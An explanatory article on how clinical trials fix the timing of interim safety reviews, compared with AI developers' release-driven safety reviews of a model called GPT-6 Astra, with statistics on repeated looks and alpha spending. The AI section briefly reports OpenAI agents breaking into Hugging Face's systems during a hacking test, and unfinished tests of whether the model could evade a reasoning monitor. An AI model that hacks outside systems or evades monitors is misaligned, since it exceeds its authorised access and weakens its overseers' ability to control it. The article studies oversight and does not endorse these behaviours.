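# Release-driven AI safety reviews and pre-scheduled interim analyses in clinical trials

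## Trial monitoring committees, AI release reviews and the question of timing

A data monitoring committee (DMC), which some trials call a data and safety monitoring board, is a group of outside experts that reviews the accumulating data of a clinical trial and recommends whether to continue, modify or stop it. The committee usually reviews the data at points that the trial's planners fixed before there were any results. Companies that develop AI models also review safety before they release a model, but most of these reviews have been release-driven, meaning that a planned product launch determines when the review starts, how long it lasts or when it ends. Staff and outside testers have said that the time was too short for two OpenAI models, GPT-4o in 2024 and o3 in 2025. Clinical trials are a natural place to look for a better arrangement, but it is less clear exactly what to take from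 them, partly because "control over timing" can mean several things that trials keep separate.

### Why the committee sees what the sponsor does not

A randomised trial assigns patients at random to either the treatment under test or an alternative, such as a placebo or the usual care. Since only chance separated the groups, a large enough difference in their outcomes is evidence about the treatment. The sponsor is the company or body responsible for the trial, and usually also pays for it. In a blind trial the patients, and often the doctors, do not know which treatment each patient is receiving. Results become unblinded once someone sets them out by treatment group.

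Someone has to see unblinded results while the trial is still running, because some harms can be detected only by comparing rates between the groups. *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a guidance document from the US Food and Drug Administration, gives the example of heart attacks in a trial of older patients. Some older people have heart attacks anyway, so no single case shows that the drug is to blame.

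The same comparison can do harm if the people running the trial see it. A sponsor that learned halfway through that its drug was doing nothing for survival but seemed to shorten hospital stays might be tempted to make hospital stays the main outcome, and the final statistics would then be misleading. Doctors who heard that one treatment was ahead might stop enrolling their sicker patients. FDA therefore recommends that only the committee and the statisticians who prepare its reports see the comparison. The sponsor may join the open part of the meeting, which covers matters such as recruitment and dropouts, but leaves before the closed part. A sponsor that has not seen the comparison can also change its trial in response to news from another trial without being suspected of acting on its own interim results.

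*Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial* describes requests from the UK medicines regulator during RECOVERY, a large trial of treatments for patients in hospital with COVID-19. The regulator asked the committee several times to either suspend recruitment or hand over unblinded figures on deaths. The committee held to its principle of not disclosing such figures, even to regulators. It reasoned that officials can judge a finished trial more objectively if they took no part in monitoring it.

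The DMC's independence is limited, however. The sponsor or the trial's steering committee generally appoints its members, who are paid but should have no other financial tie to the sponsor. The committee only advises the sponsor, which makes the decisions. US regulation generally does not require a committee, except for emergency research in which some patients cannot give consent. The guidance is non-binding, and FDA still listed it as a draft in July 2026, so it has not yet replaced the 2006 version.

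### One trial, from protocol to final analysis

The NUTRIREA-2 trial shows when the reviews take place. It compared feeding through the gut with feeding directly into a vein in intensive-care patients who were on ventilators and on drugs that support blood pressure. Before such a trial begins, the investigators write a protocol, which sets out whom they will enrol, what they will measure and how they will analyse it. *Impact of early enteral versus parenteral nutrition on mortality*, the protocol for this trial, made death by day 28 the main outcome. Because the trial needed many patients, the investigators also scheduled two interim analyses, or looks, which are analyses made before a trial is complete. These were planned for after 1,000 and 2,000 patients had enrolled. The monitoring board consisted of two physicians and a biostatistician, none of them otherwise involved in the trial. A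 committee of this kind also agrees a charter, its written rules, ideally before the first patient enrols.

Once recruitment starts, nobody needs to pick dates for the interim analyses. The first is due when the thousandth patient joins, so it comes later if hospitals recruit slowly. A sponsor can bring it forward only by recruiting faster, which also brings in the evidence faster.

At each look, the board was to receive unblinded results on deaths, hospital infections, blood bilirubin levels and a score of organ failure over the first week. The doctors could not be blinded because they would see how their own patients were being fed, but they would not see the aggregate results. The board was to keep the results of each look to itself unless they led it to request an early stop. Otherwise, recruitment would continue to the next look. According to FDA, the most frequent recommendation after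 an interim review is to continue the trial as designed.

Planners often also decide in advance how large a difference would justify stopping a trial. ALBICS, a trial of albumin solution in heart-surgery patients, had one interim analysis, after 600 patients had joined and completed 90 days of follow-up. Under its protocol, *Effect and safety of 4% albumin*, the board recommends a pause or a stop if the difference in the main outcome reaches a p-value of 0.00132. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the treatments were equally good. Researchers commonly accept 0.05 at the end of a trial, so stopping early required much stronger evidence.

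After the last patient's follow-up, staff lock the database so that nobody may alter it, and the final analysis begins. In ALBICS, the hospital pharmacy that drew up the random allocation and had no part in patient care was to sort patients into blinded groups for this analysis, as it had for the interim one. By this point, a trial has either reached every review its planners specified before enrolment or stopped early at one of them.

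### One AI model, from late checkpoint to launch

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 3 September 2026, is a useful comparison because the company described its path to release in some detail. Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Pre-launch testers receive a late checkpoint, which may differ from the version that customers get.

OpenAI's internal tests came in stages, on dates the company set. In July, during a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, and tightened its rules. Under the new rules, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model had to pass an evaluation of its alignment, roughly whether it keeps to what people have authorised it to do, before employees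 could use it. Internal use was then restricted for a period before access widened. OpenAI also tested what Astra could do, and some findings took many hours to appear. In one test, the model worked for 29 hours before it produced a working attack on a web browser, and it needed 12 more to adapt the attack to the browser's official release.

Outside organisations also tested the model. One was SecureBio, a nonprofit that assesses whether models could help someone misuse biology. It had agreed with OpenAI on a testing window of five business days, from first access to the deadline for its findings, but received four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation groups have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

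The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, examined how easily a monitor could follow Astra's reasoning. OpenAI reports that limited testing time reduced the depth of the institute's analysis. The institute did not complete the tests in which the model acts over many steps, which left it less certain whether Astra could evade a monitor in practice. Because this account appears in the developer's own document, it is fairly strong evidence that the testing window constrained the work. It does not show whether completing the tests would have changed the decision to launch.

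Reviewers have little time, and the system they are testing can change before release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the AISI could not properly test whether the protections worked in the final configuration of GPT-5.5, an earlier model. OpenAI said its own tests had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified serious method of getting round its cyber safeguards, but outsiders had to rely on the company's word.

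OpenAI decided internally that Astra's safeguards were sufficient. Staff compiled a report on the safeguards, a body called the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on it, and the company's leadership made the decision. OpenAI announced that judgement on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), while its own testers were still carrying out a further round of attacks. Two days later it launched the model and published the system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a staged launch, with access for a limited set of organisations on the first day and for paying users over the following days. On 22 September OpenAI corrected some of the card's results on health questions because it had set up the original evaluation wrongly.

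OpenAI thus set the date of every step except the testers' windows, which were set by agreement, and SecureBio got less time than agreed. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often have only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. That is one person's estimate, and notice is not quite the same as access, but it suggests that SecureBio's experience was not an isolated case.

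A developer that controls its own release schedule does not always hurry. OpenAI says that it delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections, and that it held back some larger training runs for future versions until 28 August. OpenAI's own account does not give the original planned release date, so outsiders cannot tell how far the launch moved. It does show that the party with the commercial interest could move the dates in either direction while knowing the test results. A trial's sponsor may know its market well, but it normally does not know how the treatment is performing during the trial.

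### Three powers over timing

One can ask who controls the timing of a review and get different answers, depending on which of these powers one has in mind:

1. **Fixing the schedule in advance**: deciding, before there are results, when the reviews will take place.
2. **Calling an extra review**: adding a review that the schedule does not contain.
3. **Extending a review already under way**: taking longer than planned, while the decision that depends on the review waits.

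Trials usually fix the timetable for interim analyses in advance, but there are exceptions, and trials differ in who sets the timetable. The NUTRIREA-2 investigators set it themselves. In a trial of two operations for haemorrhoids, the frequency of interim analyses was to depend on the judgement of the committee's chair and its other independent members. The protocol, *A pragmatic, multicentre, randomised controlled trial comparing stapled haemorrhoidopexy*, only anticipates two interim analyses and a final one. A trial of stroke patients proposed no fixed schedule. According to *The REstart or STop Antithrombotics Randomised Trial (RESTART)*, its committee would want such a large difference before stopping the trial that the exact number of interim analyses would matter little.

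A monitoring committee may be able to call extra reviews even when it does not schedule the first one. *The coArtHA trial* describes a trial of blood-pressure treatments in Lesotho and Tanzania whose investigators planned one interim analysis, once half the target number of patients had completed their 12-week assessment. The committee would then decide whether and when further analyses were needed. *The EPICS Trial* describes a similar arrangement for a child-survival trial in Guinea-Bissau, in which the interim analyses are specified in advance but the committee may ask to amend them.

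The comparison works less well for extending a review. A DMC can ask for additional analyses if the planned ones leave it in doubt, but patients continue to receive the treatments in the meantime. To make the trial wait, it must recommend a temporary suspension until the uncertainty is resolved. FDA lists this among the recommendations a committee can make, and the sponsor may decline it. With an AI model, extending the review would naturally delay the launch, so the developer loses time in the market. The outside testers of Astra do not appear to have had the power to extend their review. The scope of the assessment narrowed when SecureBio's window shrank.

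These powers are also distinct from the power to decide. A DMC advises a sponsor much as the Safety Advisory Group advises OpenAI's leadership, and either adviser could in principle have full control over when it conducts its reviews and still have its advice rejected. A tester might also have a window of 20 business days, guaranteed in writing a year ahead, but no right to an extension or a second window.

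Once these powers are separated, trials could support either of two lessons. The first is that AI reviewers should set their own timing, because a review is less independent when someone else chooses its date. The committees that choose when to do their interim analyses seem to support this. The second, more modest lesson is that someone should fix the timing before the results and the state of the market are known. Who fixes it matters less. NUTRIREA-2, where the investigators chose the dates and the board accepted them, seems to fit the second lesson better.

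## How the dates of interim analyses are set and who may change them

A trial's planners can schedule an interim analysis by calendar time, by enrolment or by the number of events, which are outcomes such as deaths or infections among the patients. According to FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006), planners most often space the analyses by time or by the amount of information accrued. The choice affects how much evidence the committee has when it meets and how much the sponsor can influence the date.

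### Calendar, enrolment and events

Suppose investigators plan to recruit 2,000 patients evenly over 24 months and follow each for a year. One patient in ten dies during that year, with the deaths spread evenly across it, so the investigators expect 200 deaths. The table shows the date of the first interim analysis under three rules, both when recruitment goes to plan and when it runs at half the planned speed.

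| Rule for the first look | Recruitment to plan | Recruitment at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months after the first patient joins | Month 12, with 50 deaths | Month 12, with 25 deaths |
| When the 1,000th patient joins | Month 12, with 50 deaths | Month 24, with 75 deaths |
| When the 100th death occurs | Month 18, with 100 deaths | Month 30, with 100 deaths |

The information fraction is the share of a trial's planned information that has accrued by an interim analysis. In this trial it is the number of deaths so far divided by 200. Under the event rule it is always 50%, however slowly patients join. Under the calendar rule it could be as low as 12.5%, and the committee would then be comparing two treatments on the basis of 25 deaths.

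The event rule's drawback is that nobody knows the date of the analysis in advance. In the slow trial, the committee would not review the data until month 30, which is a long time if the treatment is harming people. A committee can therefore meet at regular intervals to check for harm and still leave the analysis of benefit until the hundredth death. FDA suggests that annual meetings may be enough for some trials. The right frequency depends on how fast the planners expect patients to join and events to occur, and on how risky the treatments seem.

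Enrolment is easy to count, but newly enrolled patients don't yet provide any information about the treatment. Some planners therefore count only patients who have finished a period of follow-up, as the ALBICS planners did.

Recruitment speed affects the date of an interim analysis under both the enrolment rule and the event rule, but under the event rule the date also depends on how quickly events are confirmed. Many sponsors appoint separate experts, who do not know which treatment each patient received, to check whether each reported heart attack or infection meets the protocol's definition. If those experts or the laboratories fall behind, the official count lags behind the true one and the analysis happens late. An event rule takes the choice of date away from the sponsor only if events are counted promptly.

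### From the trigger to the recommendation

Once the trial reaches its trigger, the staff set a data cut-off, the date after which they leave new events out of the analysis. Hospitals keep sending records, so without a cut-off the figures would keep changing. The staff then clean the data by chasing missing records, resolving contradictions and having unconfirmed events confirmed or rejected. Cleaning makes the data more reliable, but they are older by the time the monitoring committee sees them. FDA warns that a committee cannot ensure the safety of current patients if the data it receives are out of date.

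A statistician next combines the cleaned data with the list of who received which treatment, and writes the report. FDA prefers this person to come from outside the sponsor and to have no part in running the trial. Traditionally the trial's own main statistician did this, and FDA acknowledged in 2006 that the arrangement had mostly worked well. But when the trial's leaders discuss changing the design, a statistician who has seen the interim results knows which option would favour the treatment, and may reveal it even without speaking.

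The report, like the meeting, has an open part and a closed part. Printed copies of the closed part often label the groups A and B in case someone loses a copy, and the members receive the key separately. FDA advises against withholding the key from them. The members need to know which group is which because a committee may reasonably stop a trial on weaker evidence when the new treatment looks harmful than when it looks beneficial.

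The statistician who prepared the comparison presents it in the closed session. The committee then gives the sponsor its recommendation, ideally both in writing and in person. If the committee wants no changes, one sentence saying so is enough. If it does want changes, FDA suggests disclosing only the data the sponsor needs to make a sensible decision, since the trial may continue and the sponsor should remain as blind as possible. The committee keeps the minutes of the closed session to itself until the trial ends.

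FDA gives no standard duration for any of these steps. It expects the sponsor and the committee to decide, preferably at a first meeting before the trial begins, how long before each meeting members will receive the report.

### What the charter should fix

FDA's 2024 draft guidance recommends that the committee's charter prespecify the meeting schedule, when additional meetings might take place, and the conditions for convening ad hoc meetings. The charter should also give the timetable for interim analyses and its basis, taken from the protocol or the statistical analysis plan.

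Either the sponsor or the committee can draft the charter and then seek the other's agreement. Every committee member should agree to it in writing before any interim analysis, and FDA may also ask to see it by then.

Setting the schedule before anyone sees interim results matters more than who writes it. Someone who has seen the results could propose an extra look because the treatment is ahead this month, or postpone one because it is behind. If everyone accepted the schedule beforehand, outsiders can check whether this has happened. Agreeing in advance also gives the committee some leverage, since a member who thinks the planned looks are too far apart can object before agreeing to the charter.

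The 2006 guidance already listed a schedule of meetings among a charter's usual contents. It mentioned that extra meetings might occasionally be necessary, for example when a safety problem seemed to be emerging or important news arrived from outside the trial, but it did not include the conditions for them in that list. The 2024 draft adds those conditions. This modest change is useful because a committee with a written right to meet does not have to negotiate for it during a crisis. FDA leaves the question of who may call an ad hoc meeting to each charter.

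FDA has still not finalised the draft. Its *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, which lists the drug guidances it issued from January to October 2026, contains no final version. Advisers to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, proposed formal monitoring committees in 1967. The agency is now reconsidering its own rules, and NIH (2026) scheduled a webinar for 13 May to hear comments on a modernised policy for data and safety monitoring.

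International guidance is also changing. In June 2025, the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree common standards, endorsed a draft of its *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), known as E20. An adaptive design allows changes during the trial, based on its accumulating data, as long as the planners specified them in advance. FDA counts an interim analysis with prespecified stopping criteria as a simple adaptive design, so E20 could affect many ordinary interim analyses as well as more elaborate designs. FDA published its own copy, *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), that September as a draft that is not for implementation, and its 2026 list does not include a final version either.

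ICH adopted a second annex to E6(R3), its standard for conducting trials, on 3 June 2026. According to Becaris Publishing's *ICH E6(R3) Annex 2 adopted*, the annex covers trials that take place partly outside clinics, trials with elements of routine care, and data from everyday medical practice. These subjects have little direct bearing on who schedules an interim analysis.

### What the sponsor controls and what the committee can do alone

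The sponsor has a large part in setting the schedule because it is responsible for the protocol, which gives either the dates of the interim analyses or the considerations that will determine them. The sponsor or the trial's steering committee usually also proposes the statistical approach, although FDA wants the monitoring committee to review it before it becomes final. Since the sponsor generally also appoints, instructs and pays the monitoring committee, FDA concluded that such committees are rarely, if ever, entirely independent, and described independence as a matter of degree.

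The sponsor may still propose amendments after the trial has started. The monitoring committee may know more about medicine and have less money at stake, but FDA prefers most proposals to come from the sponsor or the steering committee, because they have not seen the interim results. FDA therefore recommends that the charter bar the monitoring committee from helping to redesign the trial after it has reviewed unblinded data.

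Safety is the main exception. The committee may use the results it has seen to recommend lowering a dose, excluding patients at particular risk or telling participants about a newly discovered danger. The sponsor can act before consulting FDA if it learns of an imminent hazard to patients.

FDA thus gives power over the design mainly to people who have not seen the comparative results, even when they have a financial interest in the outcome. This fits the more modest of the two lessons that trials might offer AI reviewers, because what people know when they choose the timing matters more than who they are. The arrangement works only because the sponsor is blinded. A sponsor that could see the comparative results would have a motive to move an interim analysis and the knowledge to choose a favorable time.

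The committee has more freedom in how it investigates. It can ask for data and analyses outside the statistical plan, such as an estimate of the trial's chance of meeting its success criteria. FDA expects the committee to have easy and timely access to additional data it considers important. If the sponsor has allowed its own people into the closed session, FDA recommends that the committee be able to meet without them. The committee can hold an extra meeting if the charter's conditions allow, and some protocols, such as coArtHA's, leave every interim analysis after the first to the committee's discretion.

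If an extra look at the data reveals a serious harm, the committee can recommend stopping at once. It has to be more careful with an unexpected benefit, because each additional look makes it more likely that an impressive difference will appear by chance. Planners usually set thresholds that limit the overall risk of a false positive. The committee need not recommend stopping whenever the results cross a threshold, since there may be a worrying side effect to consider, for example. But if it recommends stopping for benefit before the results cross one, and the sponsor agrees, the trial loses its protection against a false positive and the results may be hard to interpret.

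The committee cannot compel the sponsor to act on its findings, and FDA wrote in 2006 that it would "rarely, if ever" tell a sponsor which decision to make. The agency may ask, through the sponsor, to speak with the committee when it has important safety information about the same product from another trial.

### Trials too short for a committee to help

All of this assumes the trial will still be running when the committee meets. Suppose a trial enrols all its patients in eight weeks, and cleaning the data and preparing a report takes six weeks. An interim analysis triggered halfway through enrolment would reach the committee in week ten, two weeks after the last patient had joined. It would then be too late to protect anyone by halting enrolment, or by halting treatment if each patient took it for only a few days.

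FDA recognises this difficulty and says that convening a committee to review interim data may be impractical and of little value if a trial is likely to enrol its patients quickly and follow them only briefly. Trials of treatments that relieve symptoms are often this short, but most of them do not need a committee because the outcomes are less serious and there is seldom an ethical reason to stop early for benefit.

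Some short trials are dangerous, however, and for these FDA's 2024 draft suggests planned pauses. In a dose-escalation trial, investigators give a low dose to one small group of patients before they give a higher dose to the next. A pause between the two gives the committee time to examine the low-dose results before anyone receives the higher dose. FDA had already described pausing a trial before it enrols another group of patients in 2006. The draft's other option is to use one or more independent monitors, who can review the data faster than a full committee.

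A planned pause makes patients wait for the committee's review by default, whereas in an ordinary trial they wait only if the committee recommends a suspension. The investigators lose some time even if the low dose turns out to be harmless, which is presumably why FDA raises the idea for short trials in which committee oversight is critical rather than recommending it generally. The guidance does not specify how long a pause should last or whether the committee may extend it, so a sponsor could schedule one too short to be useful.

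The planned pause is the arrangement in FDA's guidance most similar to a safety review that has to finish before a product launch. The resemblance is limited because the pause protects the next group of patients in a trial, who are few and have agreed to take part, whereas a launch exposes the public.

### The schedule change in the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine trial

The sponsors of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine trial tied its interim analyses to the number of COVID-19 cases, and they changed the schedule while the trial was under way. The first analysis was to take place once 32 participants, counting both the vaccine and placebo groups, had developed COVID-19, and the trial was to continue until there were at least 164 cases. Some outside experts objected that, even if the statistics were valid, 32 cases were too few for a vaccine that billions of people might receive.

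They were uneasy because, with only 32 cases, a single case could shift the efficacy estimate by about 4 percentage points. If the two groups are the same size and the vaccine prevents about 90% of cases, roughly 3 of the 32 cases should be among vaccinated people and 29 among those who had the placebo, which gives an estimated efficacy of 89.7%. Moving one case from the placebo group to the vaccine group lowers the estimate to 85.7%. With 94 cases, split 8 to 86, the same change lowers it only from 90.7% to 89.4%.

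On 9 November 2020, Pfizer and BioNTech (2020) announced that, after discussions with FDA, they had recently dropped the interim analysis planned at 32 cases and moved the first analysis to a minimum of 62. By the time the discussions ended, the count had reached 94, according to Medical Laboratory Observer's *Pfizer and Biontech report COVID-19 vaccine candidate achieved promising results*. The independent monitoring committee carried out the analysis on 8 November and found evidence that the vaccine worked. Taking 164 cases as full information, the first analysis was moved from an information fraction of about 20% to a planned minimum of 38%, and it took place at 57%.

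The companies made this change after discussing it with the regulator. Whether it could have biased the result depends on what the companies knew at the time. A sponsor following an event-driven schedule needs to know roughly the total number of cases, but not how many were in each group. Castaneda, writing for the trade publication Clinical Trials Arena, reported a spokesperson as saying that the study, including the split of cases, would remain blinded until the final efficacy analysis. FDA staff generally stay blind to interim results as well.

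A sponsor that saw only the total number of cases might still guess that the vaccine was working if far fewer participants fell ill than expected from the local infection rate. The guess would be rough, because even a perfect vaccine would only halve the total when half of the participants received a placebo, and infection rates were changing quickly in the autumn of 2020. The total would be a much poorer guide than the split of cases between the vaccine and placebo groups.

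The direction of the change is also reassuring. The companies gave up an early opportunity to declare success and waited for more evidence, which if anything made a false positive less likely. If they had known how the cases were split between the vaccine and placebo groups, they could have skipped a look at which the vaccine was doing badly and waited for better results. Assuming the blinding held, there is little reason to think the new schedule distorted the estimate of efficacy. The final analysis gave an efficacy of 95%, as Pfizer and BioNTech (2020) reported nine days after the first announcement. This is consistent with an unbiased first look, but it is not an independent check, because the final analysis included the earlier cases.

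The change may have delayed the finding of efficacy, because a vaccine this effective might well have shown its benefit at 32 cases. The practical delay was probably smaller than it seems, because an earlier finding would not have been enough for the companies to apply for emergency authorisation. FDA also wanted a median of two months of safety data after the second dose, which the companies did not expect to have until the third week of November.

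Blinding protects the estimate, but a sponsor can still choose the analysis date for reasons unrelated to the data. The US presidential election was on 3 November, five days before the committee's analysis. Years later, the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee began to investigate an allegation that Pfizer had deliberately delayed testing until after the vote. Grayer's *House GOP requests records from Pfizer CEO and former executive* reports that the drug company GSK had taken the allegation to federal prosecutors. The allegation concerned remarks that Philip Dormitzer, a former Pfizer scientist, was said to have made to his new colleagues at GSK.

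Fox Business' *Republicans subpoena former Pfizer exec over timing of COVID vaccine clinical tests* quotes the House committee as writing that Dormitzer had described slowing the results down before disclosure became necessary, rather than withholding finished results. Dormitzer rejects this reading of his remarks. He said that he and others at Pfizer did "everything we could" to reach FDA as early as possible, according to Fierce Pharma's *House lawmakers probe claim Pfizer delayed COVID vaccine data*. Pfizer's chief executive has said that the timing had nothing to do with politics.

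These accounts do not establish that anyone slowed the trial for political reasons, but the allegation does reveal a weakness in event-driven schedules. A sponsor that doesn't know how cases are divided between the trial arms still knows when the election is. If it also controls how quickly laboratories confirm cases, it has some control over when the count reaches the number that triggers an analysis, regardless of the protocol. A monitoring committee could guard against this if its charter gave it regular reports on how many suspected cases were awaiting confirmation and for how long.

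## Why the schedule is fixed before anyone sees results

The change to the Pfizer-BioNTech schedule would have been more worrying if the companies had known how the cases were split between the vaccine and placebo groups. The reason is what happens when a committee tests a growing set of data more than once.

### How repeated looks produce false positives

Suppose that the new treatment makes no difference in the trial from the previous section, where the investigators expect 200 deaths. Each death is then about equally likely to occur in either group, so the gap between the two death counts behaves like the gap between heads and tails in a series of coin tosses. After 100 deaths, the standard deviation of the gap, which is roughly its typical size, is the square root of 100, or 10. Dividing the observed gap by its standard deviation gives a z-score. If 60 patients have died in one group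 and 40 in the other, the gap is 20 and the z-score is 2. When a treatment has no effect, a single z-score is above 1.96 or below -1.96 only 5% of the time, which is the usual limit on the false positive rate.

Now suppose the committee calculates the z-score at several points and declares a difference the first time it exceeds 1.96. Chance can produce a gap between the groups that later closes, just as a tally of coin tosses can be lopsided partway through and finish almost level. A committee that tests often will stop the trial over some gaps that would have closed before a single final test. Proschan, Lan and Wittes (2006), in *Statistical Monitoring of Clinical Trials*, compare this to judging a dart thrower who takes ten throws to hit the target.

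Armitage, McPherson and Rowe showed in 1969 how to calculate the risk. The table gives figures from Proschan and colleagues for a committee that uses 1.96 at every look.

| Number of looks | False positives, evenly spaced looks | False positives, worst possible spacing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 19.3% | 40.1% |
| 100 | 37.3% | 99.4% |

Five independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, would give at least one 22.6% of the time. Five evenly spaced looks carry a lower risk because each one reuses the data from earlier looks. If the gap was unremarkable at 160 deaths, it probably still is at 200. The overlap shrinks when each look has many times more data than the one before, and the risk then approaches that of independent tests.

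Very early looks add most of the risk of a false positive, because when only a handful of patients have died, most of the deaths can easily fall in one group by chance. With eight evenly spaced looks, the total risk is 17.6%. The first four account for 12.6 percentage points of that, the same as the total risk in a complete trial with four looks.

Most doctors were unlikely to read the mathematical papers on this. Klim McPherson, who co-wrote the 1969 calculation, explained the problem in a two-page note in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1974. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) reports that he showed a trial with ten looks could keep its overall risk at 5% by requiring a p-value of 1.07% at each look. He also wanted protocols to specify the number and timing of the looks. Regulators in the United States and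 Europe did not endorse designs of this kind until 1998, partly because statisticians had spent two decades arguing about which thresholds were best.

### Raising the threshold

Stuart Pocock's method, published in 1977, uses the same raised threshold at every look. With five evenly spaced looks the z-score must exceed 2.413, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.016. With ten looks it must exceed 2.555, which is almost the same as McPherson's rule.

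The drawback of Pocock's rule is that it makes success harder at the final analysis. A trial with five looks that finishes with a z-score of 2.2 (a p-value of 0.028) fails under the rule, although it would have succeeded if nobody had looked at the data earlier. To keep a 90% chance of detecting the effect they are looking for, the investigators would need to enroll 21% more patients. Pocock later cautioned against using the method.

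Haybittle suggested in 1971 that committees use a z-score threshold of 3 at every interim look and the ordinary 1.96 at the end. This is simple and raises the overall risk of a false positive only slightly, but it can produce an absurd result. Proschan and colleagues imagine a trial whose z-score is 2.8 at the fourth of five looks, so the committee continues. Among the remaining patients, the new treatment does somewhat worse than the old one, with a z-score of −1. The z-score for the whole trial falls to 2.06, but the treatment now passes because the final threshold is only 1.96.

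O'Brien and Fleming avoided this in 1979 with a threshold that falls gradually. It depends on the information fraction, which in the trial with 200 expected deaths is the share of those deaths that have occurred. Information here means precision, measured as the inverse of the variance of the estimated difference between the treatments. In a trial that compares averages, such as average blood pressure, the information fraction is usually the number of patients measured divided by the number planned. Penn State's course page *Alpha Spending Function approach* gives the example of 400 patients out of a planned 500, a fraction of 0.8.

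If *t* is the information fraction, the O'Brien-Fleming threshold is

threshold = *c* ÷ √*t*

where the constant *c* depends on the number of looks and is 2.040 for five. The next table applies both methods to the trial with 200 expected deaths. The "gap" is the approximate difference in deaths between the two groups that would cross the threshold.

| Deaths so far | Information fraction | Pocock z-score | Pocock gap | O'Brien-Fleming z-score | O'Brien-Fleming gap |
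|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.2 | 2.41 | 15 | 4.56 | 29 |
| 80 | 0.4 | 2.41 | 22 | 3.23 | 29 |
| 120 | 0.6 | 2.41 | 26 | 2.63 | 29 |
| 160 | 0.8 | 2.41 | 31 | 2.28 | 29 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 2.41 | 34 | 2.04 | 29 |

Under O'Brien and Fleming's rule, the committee needs the same gap of about 29 deaths between the groups whenever it looks. After 40 deaths, this would mean roughly 35 in one group and 5 in the other, so the trial will hardly ever stop that early. If the treatment did nothing for the rest of the trial, later deaths would on average fall equally in both groups, and a gap that had just reached 29 would have an even chance of finishing at 29 or more. The committee therefore stops for benefit only when the trial would have at least an even chance of succeeding even if the treatment had no further effect.

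Because the final threshold is close to 1.96, five looks require only about 3% more patients. There are also medical reasons to want strong evidence early on, since doctors may still be learning the protocol and the first patients to enrol may differ from later ones.

The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial (BHAT), which compared propranolol with a placebo in 3,837 patients, used this method. Its monitoring board planned seven meetings with O'Brien-Fleming thresholds. DeMets and Lan (1994) recount in *Interim Analysis* that the z-score fell just short of the threshold at the fifth meeting. At the sixth it was 2.82, well above the required 2.23. The board ended the trial almost a year early after a long discussion, partly about whether stopping would leave doctors unsure of the drug's effects beyond three years.

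Some statisticians later criticised the procedure. O'Brien and Fleming's calculation assumed a fixed number of looks with equal numbers of deaths between them, but the board had met on calendar dates, so the number of new deaths varied between meetings. Nobody was sure what thresholds the board should have used if it had met between the fifth and sixth meetings, or again a month after the sixth.

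### A budget instead of a timetable

*Discrete Sequential Boundaries for Clinical Trials* (Lan and DeMets, 1983) describes a method that doesn't require planners to fix the number or dates of interim analyses in advance. Before anyone monitors the data, they must choose an alpha-spending function. This function sets how much of the trial's permitted risk of a false positive, called alpha, may have been used by each information fraction, which is the share of the planned statistical information collected so far. It starts at zero and reaches the full alpha at the end of the trial.

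At each look, the statistician sets the threshold so that the total risk so far equals the amount the function allows. The calculation uses only the current and earlier looks, so the committee can add, drop or move later looks without making an earlier threshold wrong.

The usual 5% risk covers errors in both directions, so the risk of wrongly declaring the new treatment better is half of that, or 0.025. For this one-sided budget, the function that imitates O'Brien and Fleming's thresholds is

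α(*t*) = 2 × (1 − Φ(2.241 ÷ √*t*))

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a z-score falls below *x* if the treatment has no effect. The number 2.241 makes the function equal 0.025 when *t* is 1.

Suppose the committee for the trial with 200 expected deaths plans one interim look, at the hundredth death. The information fraction is 0.5, and dividing 2.241 by its square root gives 3.17. The chance of a z-score above 3.17 is about 0.00076, and doubling it gives 0.0015, the amount the committee may spend at this look. The interim threshold is 2.96, because a z-score exceeds it by chance with about that probability. If the trial continues, about 0.0235 remains in the budget for the final analysis, where the threshold is 1.97.

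Suppose the committee cannot meet at the planned time and brings the look forward to the eightieth death. The information fraction falls to 0.4. Dividing 2.241 by the square root of 0.4 gives 3.54, so the committee may spend only about 0.0004, and the threshold rises to 3.36. Meeting early doesn't reduce the overall budget, because the unspent part is available at the end, but the committee needs stronger evidence to stop. The required gap in deaths is about 30 at either time.

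At an information fraction of about 0.43, the same function would give the p-value that ALBICS required, 0.00132.

Planners who want a better chance of stopping early can choose a function that imitates Pocock's thresholds:

α(*t*) = 0.025 × ln(1 + (*e* − 1) × *t*)

This would spend 0.0155, or 62% of the budget, by the halfway point, where the threshold would be only 2.16. The simplest compromise is to spend the budget in proportion to the information collected, which would use half of it by that point.

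*Spending functions*, a chapter on the statistics software gsDesign, includes an example of a trial that departs from its planned schedule. The investigators plan five looks, after about 176, 352, 529, 705 and 881 patients. They carry out the first two almost on schedule, hold the third at 575 patients, skip the fourth, and end the trial at 875. The threshold at the third look falls from 2.69 to 2.59 because more information is available by then. The final threshold falls slightly, from 2.03 to 2.01, because the skipped look did not use its share of the allowed false-positive risk. The trial's overall false-positive risk remains within 2.5%.

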